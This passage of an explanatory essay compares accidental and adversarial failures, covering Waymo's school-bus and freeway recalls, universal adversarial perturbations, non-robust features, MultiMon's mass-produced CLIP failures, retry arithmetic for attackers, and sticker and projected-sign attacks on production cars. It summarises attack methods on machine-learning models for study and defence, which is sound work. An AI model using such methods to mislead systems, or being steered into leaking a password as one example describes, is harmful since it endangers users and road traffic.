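The number of incidents also depends on how much the cars drive. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the original investigation, reports that Waymo's system was then driving about two million miles a week. If that distance doubled and the cars drove equally well, we would expect about twice as many incidents. Miles are still an imperfect measure of exposure, because a car on a freeway at midnight has no chance of passing a stopped school bus.

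The ideal measure is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car wrongly drives on. People outside Waymo can't calculate that share because they don't have the number of times each vehicle has met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in a letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

The number of violations found also depends on how hard people look. NHTSA opened its original investigation after learning from the media about a single incident in Atlanta. The bus in the January incident in Austin had cameras that record vehicles passing it illegally. A city with such cameras will report more violations than one without them, and a school district will find more once it starts looking for Waymo cars in its footage. The totals for this fault also differ by source. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, Waymo's recall report linked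 12 citations to the fault, and NHTSA's public summary lists eight citations from Austin. These figures may all be correct, since they cover different events and periods.

Waymo's reply has the same weakness. Citations depend on police and school districts, and the first event that Waymo linked to the fault did not lead to a citation. The claim of "no citations since March" also covers the summer, when there was little to cite.

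Together, the two statements suggest that the November update fixed only part of the problem. Suppose that incidents, like citations, stopped by the end of March. All the later incidents then happened within about 19 weeks of the update. NHTSA says that they outnumber the earlier ones, which include everything from the nine weeks when the fault was widespread. If the two periods had equal numbers of incidents, the weekly average would have fallen by 53%. The second period had more, so the average must have fallen by less. If Waymo's cars now behave well around school buses, later changes probably fixed the rest of the problem. This calculation ignores growth in driving and in reporting, either of which would make the update look less effective than it was.

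### Roadworks and closed lanes

Waymo has had similar trouble on freeways. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

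Several cars made the same mistake in a day, as one would expect when every copy of a system shares a failure. If one human driver misreads a confusing set of cones, the next may well read them correctly, but cars with identical software are more likely to repeat the error until the cones are moved. This repetition makes the failure more dangerous at the time but also easier to notice. Waymo's safety committee met the day after the May events and restricted freeway driving again.

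Waymo identified two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards than to staying out of the zone. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one. All its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June, and the recall covered 3,871 of them.

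A few months later, Waymo's cars were again driving in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In another case, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

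On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. They are at very different stages:

| Recall | Condition | Reported harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | A car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it | No collisions or injuries | Still in development; no freeway driving in the meantime |
| Manual traffic control | A car may respond wrongly when police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand | One collision | Software update, complete on 6 November |

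Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the collision behind the second recall happened when a car was following an officer's directions and something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed its correction before filing the recall, as it had with the school buses. How well the correction works is still unclear. Few intersections have an officer directing traffic, and officers there are rarely blocked from view, so a month without another collision would be very weak evidence that the correction works.

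The return of the freeway problem is stronger evidence that a repair was incomplete. As with the school buses, there are no public figures for how many closed lanes the cars passed safely, so the June update may have reduced the failure rate, but it did not reduce it to zero. The autumn incidents may also have had different causes from those in the spring. A sign on a ramp, a row of cones and a line of police cars can all mean "closed lane" to a driver, but software may need to handle each of them differently. Failures that people group under one label can therefore come from several separate faults. A single fault can also produce a slice that people have no name for.

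If an operator knows the conditions in which a system fails, it can avoid them even before it has a fix. Waymo doesn't yet know how to make its cars handle every closed freeway lane, but it can keep them off freeways. In May, NHTSA (2026) also acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water. Waymo had only an interim remedy at that point. If the same number of errors had been scattered across all kinds of roads and weather, Waymo could have prevented them as reliably only by taking its cars off the road altogether.

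Avoidance can also mean giving up many cases in which the system would have worked. Most freeway journeys involve no closed lane, but Waymo has given up all of them to prevent a failure that occurs on a few. The more precisely engineers can describe the condition that causes a failure, the less they have to give up. If Waymo could get a complete and current list of lane closures, for example, it could send its cars around them and reopen the rest of the network. The June remedy included a step in this direction for closures that road authorities had planned, but rolling roadblocks don't appear on any schedule.

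## Does structure help an attacker, and does its absence stop one?

Waymo's cars drove past school buses under conditions they met by chance, but an adversary can create such conditions on purpose.

The error rate in ordinary use and the error rate under attack therefore depend on different things:

- Ordinary error rate = the sum, over all conditions, of how often each condition occurs × how often the system fails under it
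- Error rate under attack = the highest failure rate among the conditions the attacker can produce

Suppose a system always fails under one condition, and only then, and that the condition occurs in one of every 100,000 inputs. Its ordinary error rate is 0.001%. An attacker who can produce the condition can raise the error rate to 100%, however rare the condition normally is. Few attackers could do this to a car that fails only in freezing fog, because they would have to create the fog.

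*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes this problem in cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that machines use to check each other's identity. Most involve only two to five messages, yet one protocol from 1982 had a serious flaw that nobody noticed for 12 years, and another, which Needham had helped to design, kept its flaw for 17. The paper compares a network under an adversary's control to a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". It calls this Satan's computer, and the ordinary kind, where things go wrong by accident, Murphy's. Schneier (2001) writes in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that reliable software has to cope with random faults, while secure software has to cope with someone who causes the worst fault repeatedly.

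One of their examples is a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card, next to the account number, but nothing linked the two. A criminal changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdrew the victim's money with his own PIN. A worn or damaged card would almost never carry another customer's valid account number and an intact PIN, so tests with random faults would probably have missed the problem. The criminal taught the trick to others, and the bank eventually moved to fully online processing. The flaw was easy to exploit once known, and a single design change removed it, but only after thieves had used it.

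### Copies that fail together

An attack on one cash card worked on the bank's other cards because they all had the same design. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applies the same reasoning to weapons that would choose their own targets. Identical weapons would probably share any flaw, as Waymo's cars do, so militaries should consider the damage all the weapons could do together. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make exactly the same mistake.

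Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of firing on the wrong target on a given day. On average ten of them will do so, and the number will almost never exceed 25. Now suppose 1,000 identical weapons all fire on the wrong target whenever a certain condition is present, which happens on 1% of days. The average is still ten mistakes a day, but there are 1,000 on those days and none on the rest. An enemy who discovers the condition can create it on a day of their choosing and make all 1,000 weapons fire on the wrong target.

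Scharre also describes "behavioral hacking", in which an adversary exploits a system's predictable behaviour without breaking into it. His example is the flash crash of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with using high-frequency trading algorithms to manipulate the market, and a senior regulator said he was significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Other researchers found several contributing causes, so it is hard to say how much of the crash he caused.

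Fully autonomous weapons hardly existed in 2016, and Scharre's case rests on analogy and reasoning. For image classifiers, there are measurements.

### One pattern for most images

Early attacks on image classifiers needed a new calculation for every picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed that a single faint pattern could change a classifier's answer on most pictures. They computed one pattern for each of six networks from 10,000 training images, then added it to 50,000 new images. The pattern was almost invisible because it changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. It changed the network's answer on 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network.

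On one network, the universal pattern changed the answer on 85% of images, while random noise of the same overall strength changed it on 10%.

The failure counts as systematic because the error recurs on most images that contain the pattern. But no camera would produce the pattern by accident, so an ordinary accuracy test would never reveal the failure, however many photographs it included.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the borders between labels. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label, and an attack pushes an image over a nearby border. Across different images, the shortest pushes over the border lay mostly within a small set of directions. A random pattern built from the 100 most important directions changed the answer on nearly 38% of new images. If the borders near different images ran in unrelated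 directions, a push that worked on one image would rarely work on another, and a universal pattern would need to be at least ten times as strong as the one the researchers found.

The patterns also worked on other networks. When the researchers applied each network's pattern to the other five, it changed the answer on 39% to 74% of images. An attacker could therefore prepare a pattern on one network and have a fair chance of fooling a second without seeing the second network's inner workings.

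The same shared structure gave the defender only limited help in one experiment, even though one weakness accounts for most of the errors. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on a mixture of clean and altered images, the success rate of a newly computed pattern fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%. A second round of retraining raised it to 80.0%, and further rounds did no better than the first. This may be partly because each network has many universal patterns that differ considerably from one another, so training on ten of them leaves others that still work. Each round made only five extra passes through the data, so longer retraining might have achieved more.

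### Useful patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the borders were badly placed because the networks had learned real patterns in the photographs, rather than because they were badly trained. Some of these patterns are too faint for people to notice but help predict the right label. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, and an attacker can then alter the faint ones without changing what a person sees.

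Their definitions make this precise. Suppose there are two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and that a feature *f* turns an image *x* into a number. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed, *δ*, to each image:

average of the lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) > 0

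A useful, non-robust feature helps a model classify images correctly, but a faint change to the pixels can make it indicate the wrong class. The shape of a dog's ears would be a robust feature, because such a change can't turn them into a cat's ears.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information by building a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a trained classifier identified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this throughout the training set, trained a new classifier on it, and tested that classifier on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

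| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, each class always given the same new label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most surprising because the visible content of the training images is misleading. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that learned to recognise dogs by their ears would call the dogs in the test "cats". The classifier must have learned a good deal from the alterations themselves to get 43.7% right.

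This would also explain why attacks transfer. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn many of the same faint patterns, so altering those patterns misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures and found that attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned the most from those pictures.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some adversarial errors come from information that also helps a model classify ordinary pictures accurately, so repairing them means training the model to ignore that information. This may partly explain why the winning entry in the contest Lohn and Hoffman described lost so much accuracy. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since Ilyas and colleagues also give a simple mathematical example in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

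### Are the patterns real features?

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged from the start that non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. They cited Preetum Nakkiran, who built some that exploit no useful feature. Those examples did not transfer to other models, as the theory of Ilyas and colleagues would predict.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made a broader challenge. The original experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues repeated the test with three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden patches. They reasoned that a feature that reflects something real about cats should be useful whatever the training method. On CIFAR-10, under the least favourable method, networks trained only on non-robust features reached about 31% of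 the accuracy of networks trained on the original pictures. The figure for robust features was 79%.

The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular way of training. Attacks transferred well between three different network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when the design was the same.

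The two groups disagree about whether the faint patterns are features, but both found that attacks transfer between networks trained in the same way. Li and colleagues' result also suggests combining models trained by different methods as a defence. The studies of shared errors in language models suggested something similar, but the more independent models in those studies were also less accurate.

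More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions to store them in. One common image classifier, ResNet-18, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. The concepts therefore have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition, and each one slightly affects the network's reading of the others:

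reading for a concept = its own strength + the sum of (each other concept's strength × its overlap with this one)

Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated concepts. An ordinary picture might contain two of them at a strength of 1, which adds 0.2 to the reading for "cat", too little to matter. If an attacker raises all 50 by 0.3, the reading rises by 1.5, more than a cat at full strength would add. The interference stays small in natural pictures because they activate few concepts at a time, but an attacker can activate combinations that would never occur naturally.

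In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best attack from the overlaps, and the attacks found by a standard search matched it closely. The share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' overlaps became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reaches a similar view from experiments on toy models and ResNet-18.

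### One description, many failures

People can't describe any of these faint patterns in words, but when they can describe a failure, the description may be enough to produce more failures. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) used a tool called MultiMon to test this on CLIP, a model that many image generators use to turn a caption into numbers before drawing. If CLIP gives "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" almost the same numbers, the generator will probably draw the same shelf for both, and at least one picture will be wrong.

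MultiMon collects pairs of captions that CLIP confuses, then uses a language model to describe what the pairs have in common and write new pairs that fit the description. With GPT-4, it found 14 kinds of failure, including confusion about negation, where objects are, and "few" and "many". Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 write 82 new pairs for each description. CLIP confused at least half the new pairs for 12 of the 14 descriptions, and at least three-quarters for seven.

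The new captions also caused errors in finished products. Tong and colleagues tried them on five image generators, including DALL-E and Midjourney, and checked the pictures by hand. The generators made mistakes on 80.0% of the pairs, compared with 20.5% of pairs from a baseline method.

Tong and colleagues could also aim the tool at a chosen subject. For self-driving, it produced five descriptions with an average success rate of 87.5%. The weakest, about the attributes of particular objects, worked 41% of the time.

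The descriptions depended on seeing real failures. When the researchers asked language models to name CLIP's weaknesses without any examples, the models named only two of the 14, and the resulting captions worked 29.3% of the time. Whoever has the failure data therefore has an advantage. For a private product, that is usually the developer, but anyone can run a freely downloadable model and collect its failures.

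Like Domino's descriptions, a description such as "ignores negation" can guide an engineer's repair, but an attacker can also use it to decide what to write. The attacker has the easier job. If half of the captions that fit a description cause an error, an attacker needs two tries on average, while an engineer whose repair handles half of those errors still has the rest to fix. The makers of the image generators may also have to replace CLIP or wait for someone else to repair it.

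### Trying again and again

If a system's errors have nothing in common, no description will produce them on demand. An attacker can still keep trying.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

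With a 1% chance per attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Lower chances only take longer:

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

Making the system ten times as reliable prevents nine out of ten accidents, but an attacker can make up for it by trying ten times as often. This may take little effort with a script that runs overnight. The majority vote of three runs, which reduced a 1% error rate to about 0.03%, would raise the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success from about 300 to about 10,000. This helps, but the defender must now run the system three times for every attempt.

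Accidents accumulate in the same way. Scharre describes the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With 60 batteries in place and 41,000 coalition flights, the system may have had millions of opportunities to make such a mistake, so two could happen even though the chance of an error at each encounter was tiny.

An attacker can exploit a failure that otherwise happens only by coincidence, as early remote car keys show. According to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, these keys used 16-bit codes, of which there are only 65,536, and drivers occasionally unlocked the wrong car because its code happened to match theirs. By the mid-1990s thieves could get devices that tried every code in turn, so they didn't need to know anything about a particular car.

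### What changes the odds

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose the average success rate is 1% because one request in ten has a 10% chance of working and the other nine have no chance. An attacker who picks a request at random and repeats it 300 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because most requests will never work. An attacker who picks a new request each time has about a 95% chance, the same as if attempts were independent. Counting repeated runs of one request as separate attacks can therefore badly overstate the danger, and testing only repeated runs can understate it.

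Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts. A thief's device that tries the key codes in order is certain to succeed within 65,536 attempts, while one that guesses at random has only a 63% chance of succeeding in that many. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better still. The formula is a useful baseline, but red teams have to measure how success grows with attempts on a real system.

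A limit on attempts is a strong defence against errors that occur at random on each attempt. If a system locks an attacker out after five tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 4.9% chance overall. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts has 5,000 tries. The limit also fails if errors repeat on the same inputs and the attacker can search a private copy of the system for an input that works, then use it on the real one.

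Detection can help even without a fixed limit. Suppose the defender notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds first is

*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

If a diffuse failure gives each attempt a 1% chance of success and the defender notices one failed attempt in 20, an attacker who keeps trying will succeed before being noticed only about 17% of the time. The same detection may be useless when the failure is systematic, because an attacker who knows the condition that triggers it makes no failed attempts.

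The attacker also usually wants a particular error. If an AI agent does something wrong in 1% of attempts, and only one in 100 of those errors is the kind the attacker wants, such as sending a password to a stranger, the chance per attempt is 0.01%. The attacker then needs nearly 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of success. This rarity protects the defender less when a single success is enough to do lasting harm, as with a stolen password.

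### Scattered errors can be close to every input

An attacker who can adjust an input in small steps may be able to start from one that the system handles correctly and move to the nearest error, rather than guess at random. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (originally *Adversarial Spheres*) that the distance to that error can be very short in a space with many dimensions, even when errors are extremely rare.

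They studied an artificial problem in which a network has to classify points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 500-dimensional space and have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network was trained on 50 million points and then made no errors on 20 million test points. They could still find errors by searching. The nearest error they found to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

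Their theorem explains how this is possible. If a model gets a share *e* of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most roughly

*z* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of dimensions and *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top share *e* of a bell curve. For a 1% error rate, *z* is 2.33, so with 500 dimensions the average distance is at most about 0.10. For an error rate of one in a million, *z* is 4.75 and the distance about 0.21. Making the model 10,000 times as accurate only doubles the distance to its nearest mistake.

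The proof relies on the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole. If a model's errors cover 1% of the surface, they are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap over the pole. But there is so little surface near the pole that even this cap has to reach almost to the equator, where most other points are.

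So on this sphere, the defender is best off when the errors are concentrated in one region, at least against an attacker who makes small changes. Scattering the same number of errors over the surface brings them closer to a typical input. This contradicts the intuition that diffuse errors are safer because they are harder to aim at.

The theorem assumes that the data cover a sphere evenly and that the attacker measures distance in a straight line, and it applies only to models that make errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network that was well suited to the problem. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. With only a million examples, most of its 500 key values were wrong, although its error rate was too low to measure.

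*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another defense for the same data. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about 1.41 times the radius apart, so points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and 1.84 apart on the outer one. A classifier that uses these distances can tell the spheres apart even after an attacker has moved a point slightly. This is consistent with the theorem because such a classifier makes hardly any errors on points that haven't been moved.

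Photographs don't cover a sphere evenly, either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image recognition is impossible. Real photographs may occupy a much more structured part of the space, where errors need not be so close.

The image experiments also suggest that high dimension does not fully explain these errors. Ilyas and colleagues say that theories based on high-dimensional geometry often fail to capture what they observe. If the nearest errors were just accidents of geometry, training on them should not have taught a new classifier to recognise ordinary pictures, and one faint pattern would be unlikely to cause errors on most images. The errors of real image classifiers look scattered in an ordinary test but share a good deal of structure that an attacker can use.

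Finally, an attacker can use a nearby error only if they can find it and give the network the input that causes it. Finding the nearest error is computationally hard in general, and the searches in these studies mostly relied on access to the network's inner workings. The studies also let the attacker set every value of the input exactly. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only a small part of the image, and its distance and angle change constantly as a car passes.

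## Do attacks on driving systems work outside the laboratory?

Altered road signs have fooled production cars, but much less often than early experiments on research models suggested. Those experiments tested only whether a model misread the sign. For an altered sign to cause an accident, a car's software must also find the sign in the camera image and keep misreading it as the car gets closer. The car must then act on that reading without a map, another sensor or the driver correcting the mistake.

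### From research models to a production car

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put stickers on real stop signs and photographed them. They tested two networks they had trained to read signs, which were 91% and 95.7% accurate on ordinary test images. In still photographs taken from up to 40 feet away, the less accurate network read the most successful altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit every time. It made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they checked from video filmed in a car moving at up to 20 mph. The other network misread an altered stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of still photographs and 87.5% of video frames.

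The researchers knew the inner workings of both networks and cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it in the same way. With less exact cropping, the networks classified the sign as the intended speed limit only 70% and 60% of the time, but they still failed to classify it as a stop sign in at least 90% of cases.

Before a car can read a sign, it has to find it using a different kind of network called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack did fool one.

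In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), who worked for the automotive supplier Harman, tested altered speed-limit signs on a production car. They drove the car, whose make they did not disclose, around a test range in Israel at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled its sign-recognition system, meaning that the car read the wrong limit or the system froze, which it sometimes did for about a minute. If the car ignored a sign, they counted it as a failed attack.

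Morgulis and colleagues screened about 1,500 candidate signs on their own networks and printed only a small selection, so the 40% applies only to the selected signs. They had initially expected fewer than 5% to work on the car. The signs that worked did so on almost every lap, at different speeds and in different light, so a sign that worked once would probably work again on any car with the same system. The paper gives no response from the car's maker.

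### What Tesla and Mobileye answered

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes three attacks on cars with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The lab reported that an image could switch on the car's automatic wipers, that road markings could lead the car into the oncoming lane, and that it could steer the car remotely after breaking into its computer. Morgulis and colleagues noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the road-marking attack in real driving conditions.

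Tesla had already fixed the main vulnerability behind the remote steering with software updates in 2017 and 2018. It announced no change for the other two findings. It called the wiper test unrealistic because the team had placed a television directly in front of the windscreen. It said of the lane markings that drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. It added that it had never seen a customer affected by any of this research.

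Tesla repaired the flaw in conventional software and left the driver to handle the perception errors. This fits the contrast Lohn and Hoffman draw between the two kinds of vulnerability, though Tesla may have thought the perception errors too minor to fix. Tesla's answer about the lane markings depends on an attentive driver, so it doesn't apply to robotaxis, which have no driver.

The security company McAfee tested two 2016 Teslas whose cameras came from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems. According to McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a small alteration to a 35 mph sign made the camera read it as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to accelerate towards that speed. The researcher driving braked well before the car reached 85.

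In this case the attack was easier outside the laboratory than in it. McAfee's own network had coped with partly covered signs and with stickers in random places, and it took several conspicuous changes to mislead it. It took much less to mislead the Mobileye camera. But the car accelerated only if the driver had switched on cruise control in a particular way, and apparently only in the first version of that feature. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time" and, according to Fortune (2020), did not think it posed a serious risk to motorists.

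McAfee told both companies about its findings before publishing them. Neither planned to change the existing system, but Mobileye said newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem. In what it described as very limited testing, McAfee could not reproduce the error on a 2020 vehicle with the latest camera. Newer Teslas no longer used Mobileye's cameras and did not appear to read speed signs.

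A repair that requires a new camera may take years to reach most cars. Waymo corrected its school-bus software across the whole fleet in 12 days, but the owner of a 2016 Tesla would have had to buy another car to get the repair. The failure in the Tesla was systematic and the maker apparently knew how to fix it, yet cars with the fault stayed on the road.

### Four cars and thirty tests

Harman and McAfee had each focused on a single recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study led by Ningfei Wang at the University of California, Irvine, covered four commercial vehicle models. Wang and colleagues tried attacks that had worked on research models, testing 30 combinations of attack and car function. Some attacks hid a real sign from the car, and others made it detect a sign that wasn't there.

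The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Both successes were against one car's recognition of stop signs. Wang and colleagues tried six set-ups against it. Two worked in all three runs, hence the paper's figure of 100%, and the other four never worked. Three runs is a small sample, since an attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time.

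The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, so the results might be different on a road. A slow car has more time to detect a sign than a car at normal speed, which probably makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to get the car to detect a false one.

UC Irvine (2025) announced the study in more alarming terms. It stressed how cheap the attacks were and said vulnerabilities in such systems could be "a matter of life and death". The announcement also mentioned Waymo's robotaxis, but the study tested cars that people can buy, so its results provide little evidence about Waymo.

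The average of 6.67% could also mislead in the other direction, because the risk varied by model. In these tests, three of the models resisted every attack, while two of the attacks fooled the fourth every time. An attacker who knew this would choose the fourth model.

One likely reason so few of the attacks carried over is that attacks transfer best between networks that learned in similar ways, and a carmaker's network may differ a good deal from the ones researchers use. Wang and colleagues point to another likely reason, which is what a car does after it has read a sign.

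### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

Three of the four cars kept a recognised stop sign in memory even if the camera then lost sight of it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. It is useful in ordinary driving because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view.

The memory makes hiding a sign much harder. To hide a stop sign, an attack has to succeed on every reading, because the car remembers the sign after one correct reading. If the car takes *n* independent readings as it approaches, the chance of hiding the sign is the chance of hiding it from one reading, raised to the power *n*. An attack that creates a false stop sign has to succeed only once, so its chance of success grows with each reading.

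Suppose an altered stop sign defeats 84.8% of readings, as in the drive-by test of Eykholt and colleagues, and a false sign fools only 10%. If the car takes nine readings, and each is independent of the others, the result depends heavily on how the car combines them:

| How the car decides | Real stop sign goes unnoticed | Car accepts a false stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 84.8% | 10% |
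| Majority of nine readings | 99% | 0.1% |
| Any one of nine readings, then memory | 23% | 61% |

Eykholt and colleagues expected cars to identify a sign by majority vote across video frames. Their attack would have succeeded almost every time against such a car, but a car that remembers signs it has detected would have registered the stop sign in about three approaches out of four. With the same memory, a fake sign that would otherwise work poorly succeeds more often than not.

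Successive readings are not independent, because the camera captures nearly the same picture each time. An attack that works on one reading will probably work on the next, so hiding would work more than 23% of the time and a false sign less than 61%, but neither effect would change direction.

Wang and colleagues developed measures of success that account for the memory and used them to recalculate the results of earlier attacks. Attacks that hide signs look weaker on these measures than on a count of misread frames, and attacks that fake signs look stronger. Some of the new results contradict conclusions in the original papers. Wang told UC Irvine that the memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

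Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used a drone to project false speed signs in view of a car with a Mobileye system, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*. The system registered a sign that appeared for a tenth of a second, although many people would not have noticed it. The attack worked best late in the afternoon and at night, but often succeeded in fairly bright conditions too.

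Mobileye's executives did not accept that this was spoofing. They reserved the word for inputs that a person would not be expected to recognise as a sign, and a projected speed limit sign looks like a real one. Their argument is reasonable if the projection stays up, since a human driver would obey it too, but less convincing if it disappears before a human driver can read it.

A manufacturer could guard against false signs by requiring several readings before the car stores a sign, but the car would then miss more real signs that are visible only briefly. False signs rarely occur by accident, so a manufacturer that tunes the system on ordinary driving has little reason to accept more missed signs.

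### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that nobody who wants a car to miss a stop sign needs machine learning. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it is much easier, works in any light and from any angle, and would defeat even a perfect sign reader. A subtle alteration takes effort and expertise and may not work on whichever car comes along.

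The paper adds that self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind and some junctions lack signs they should have. The cars also have to cope with road signs printed on people's T-shirts. A sign reader that resists subtle alterations but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs could make the road more dangerous.

If Gilmer and colleagues are right, the best repair is to make the car safe at a junction whether or not it sees the sign. This would be a class-level fix, protecting against wind, vandals and expert attackers without requiring designers to know how any particular attack works. Mobileye made a similar argument in response to McAfee. According to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), the company said that autonomous vehicles would not rely on cameras alone but would also use sources such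 as crowdsourced maps. A map that records stop signs and speed limits would help when a sign is altered or missing.

There is some evidence that the rest of a driving system weakens these attacks. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested whether three leading attacks on four object detectors changed what the vehicle did, for instance by causing a collision. It found limitations that kept the attacks from strongly affecting the vehicle's behavior. It also proposed a new attack that accounted for the rest of the system, so those limitations may not protect cars against someone who designs around them.

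The usual reply to the objection is that a subtle attack lasts longer, because somebody will notice and report a sign on the ground. Eykholt and colleagues made their stickers look like graffiti because people are used to seeing graffiti on signs and ignore it. McAfee found that many people who looked at its altered sign did not realise it had been changed. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtlety might give an attacker time and deniability, but they looked for a real system where an attacker would need an undetectable change and did not find a compelling one.

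An altered stop sign might also affect only cars with a particular recognition system, while people still read it correctly. Knocking the sign over endangers every driver at the junction. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to discredit one manufacturer or stop one kind of vehicle. It matters less to someone who only wants to cause a crash, and the objection seems right in that case.

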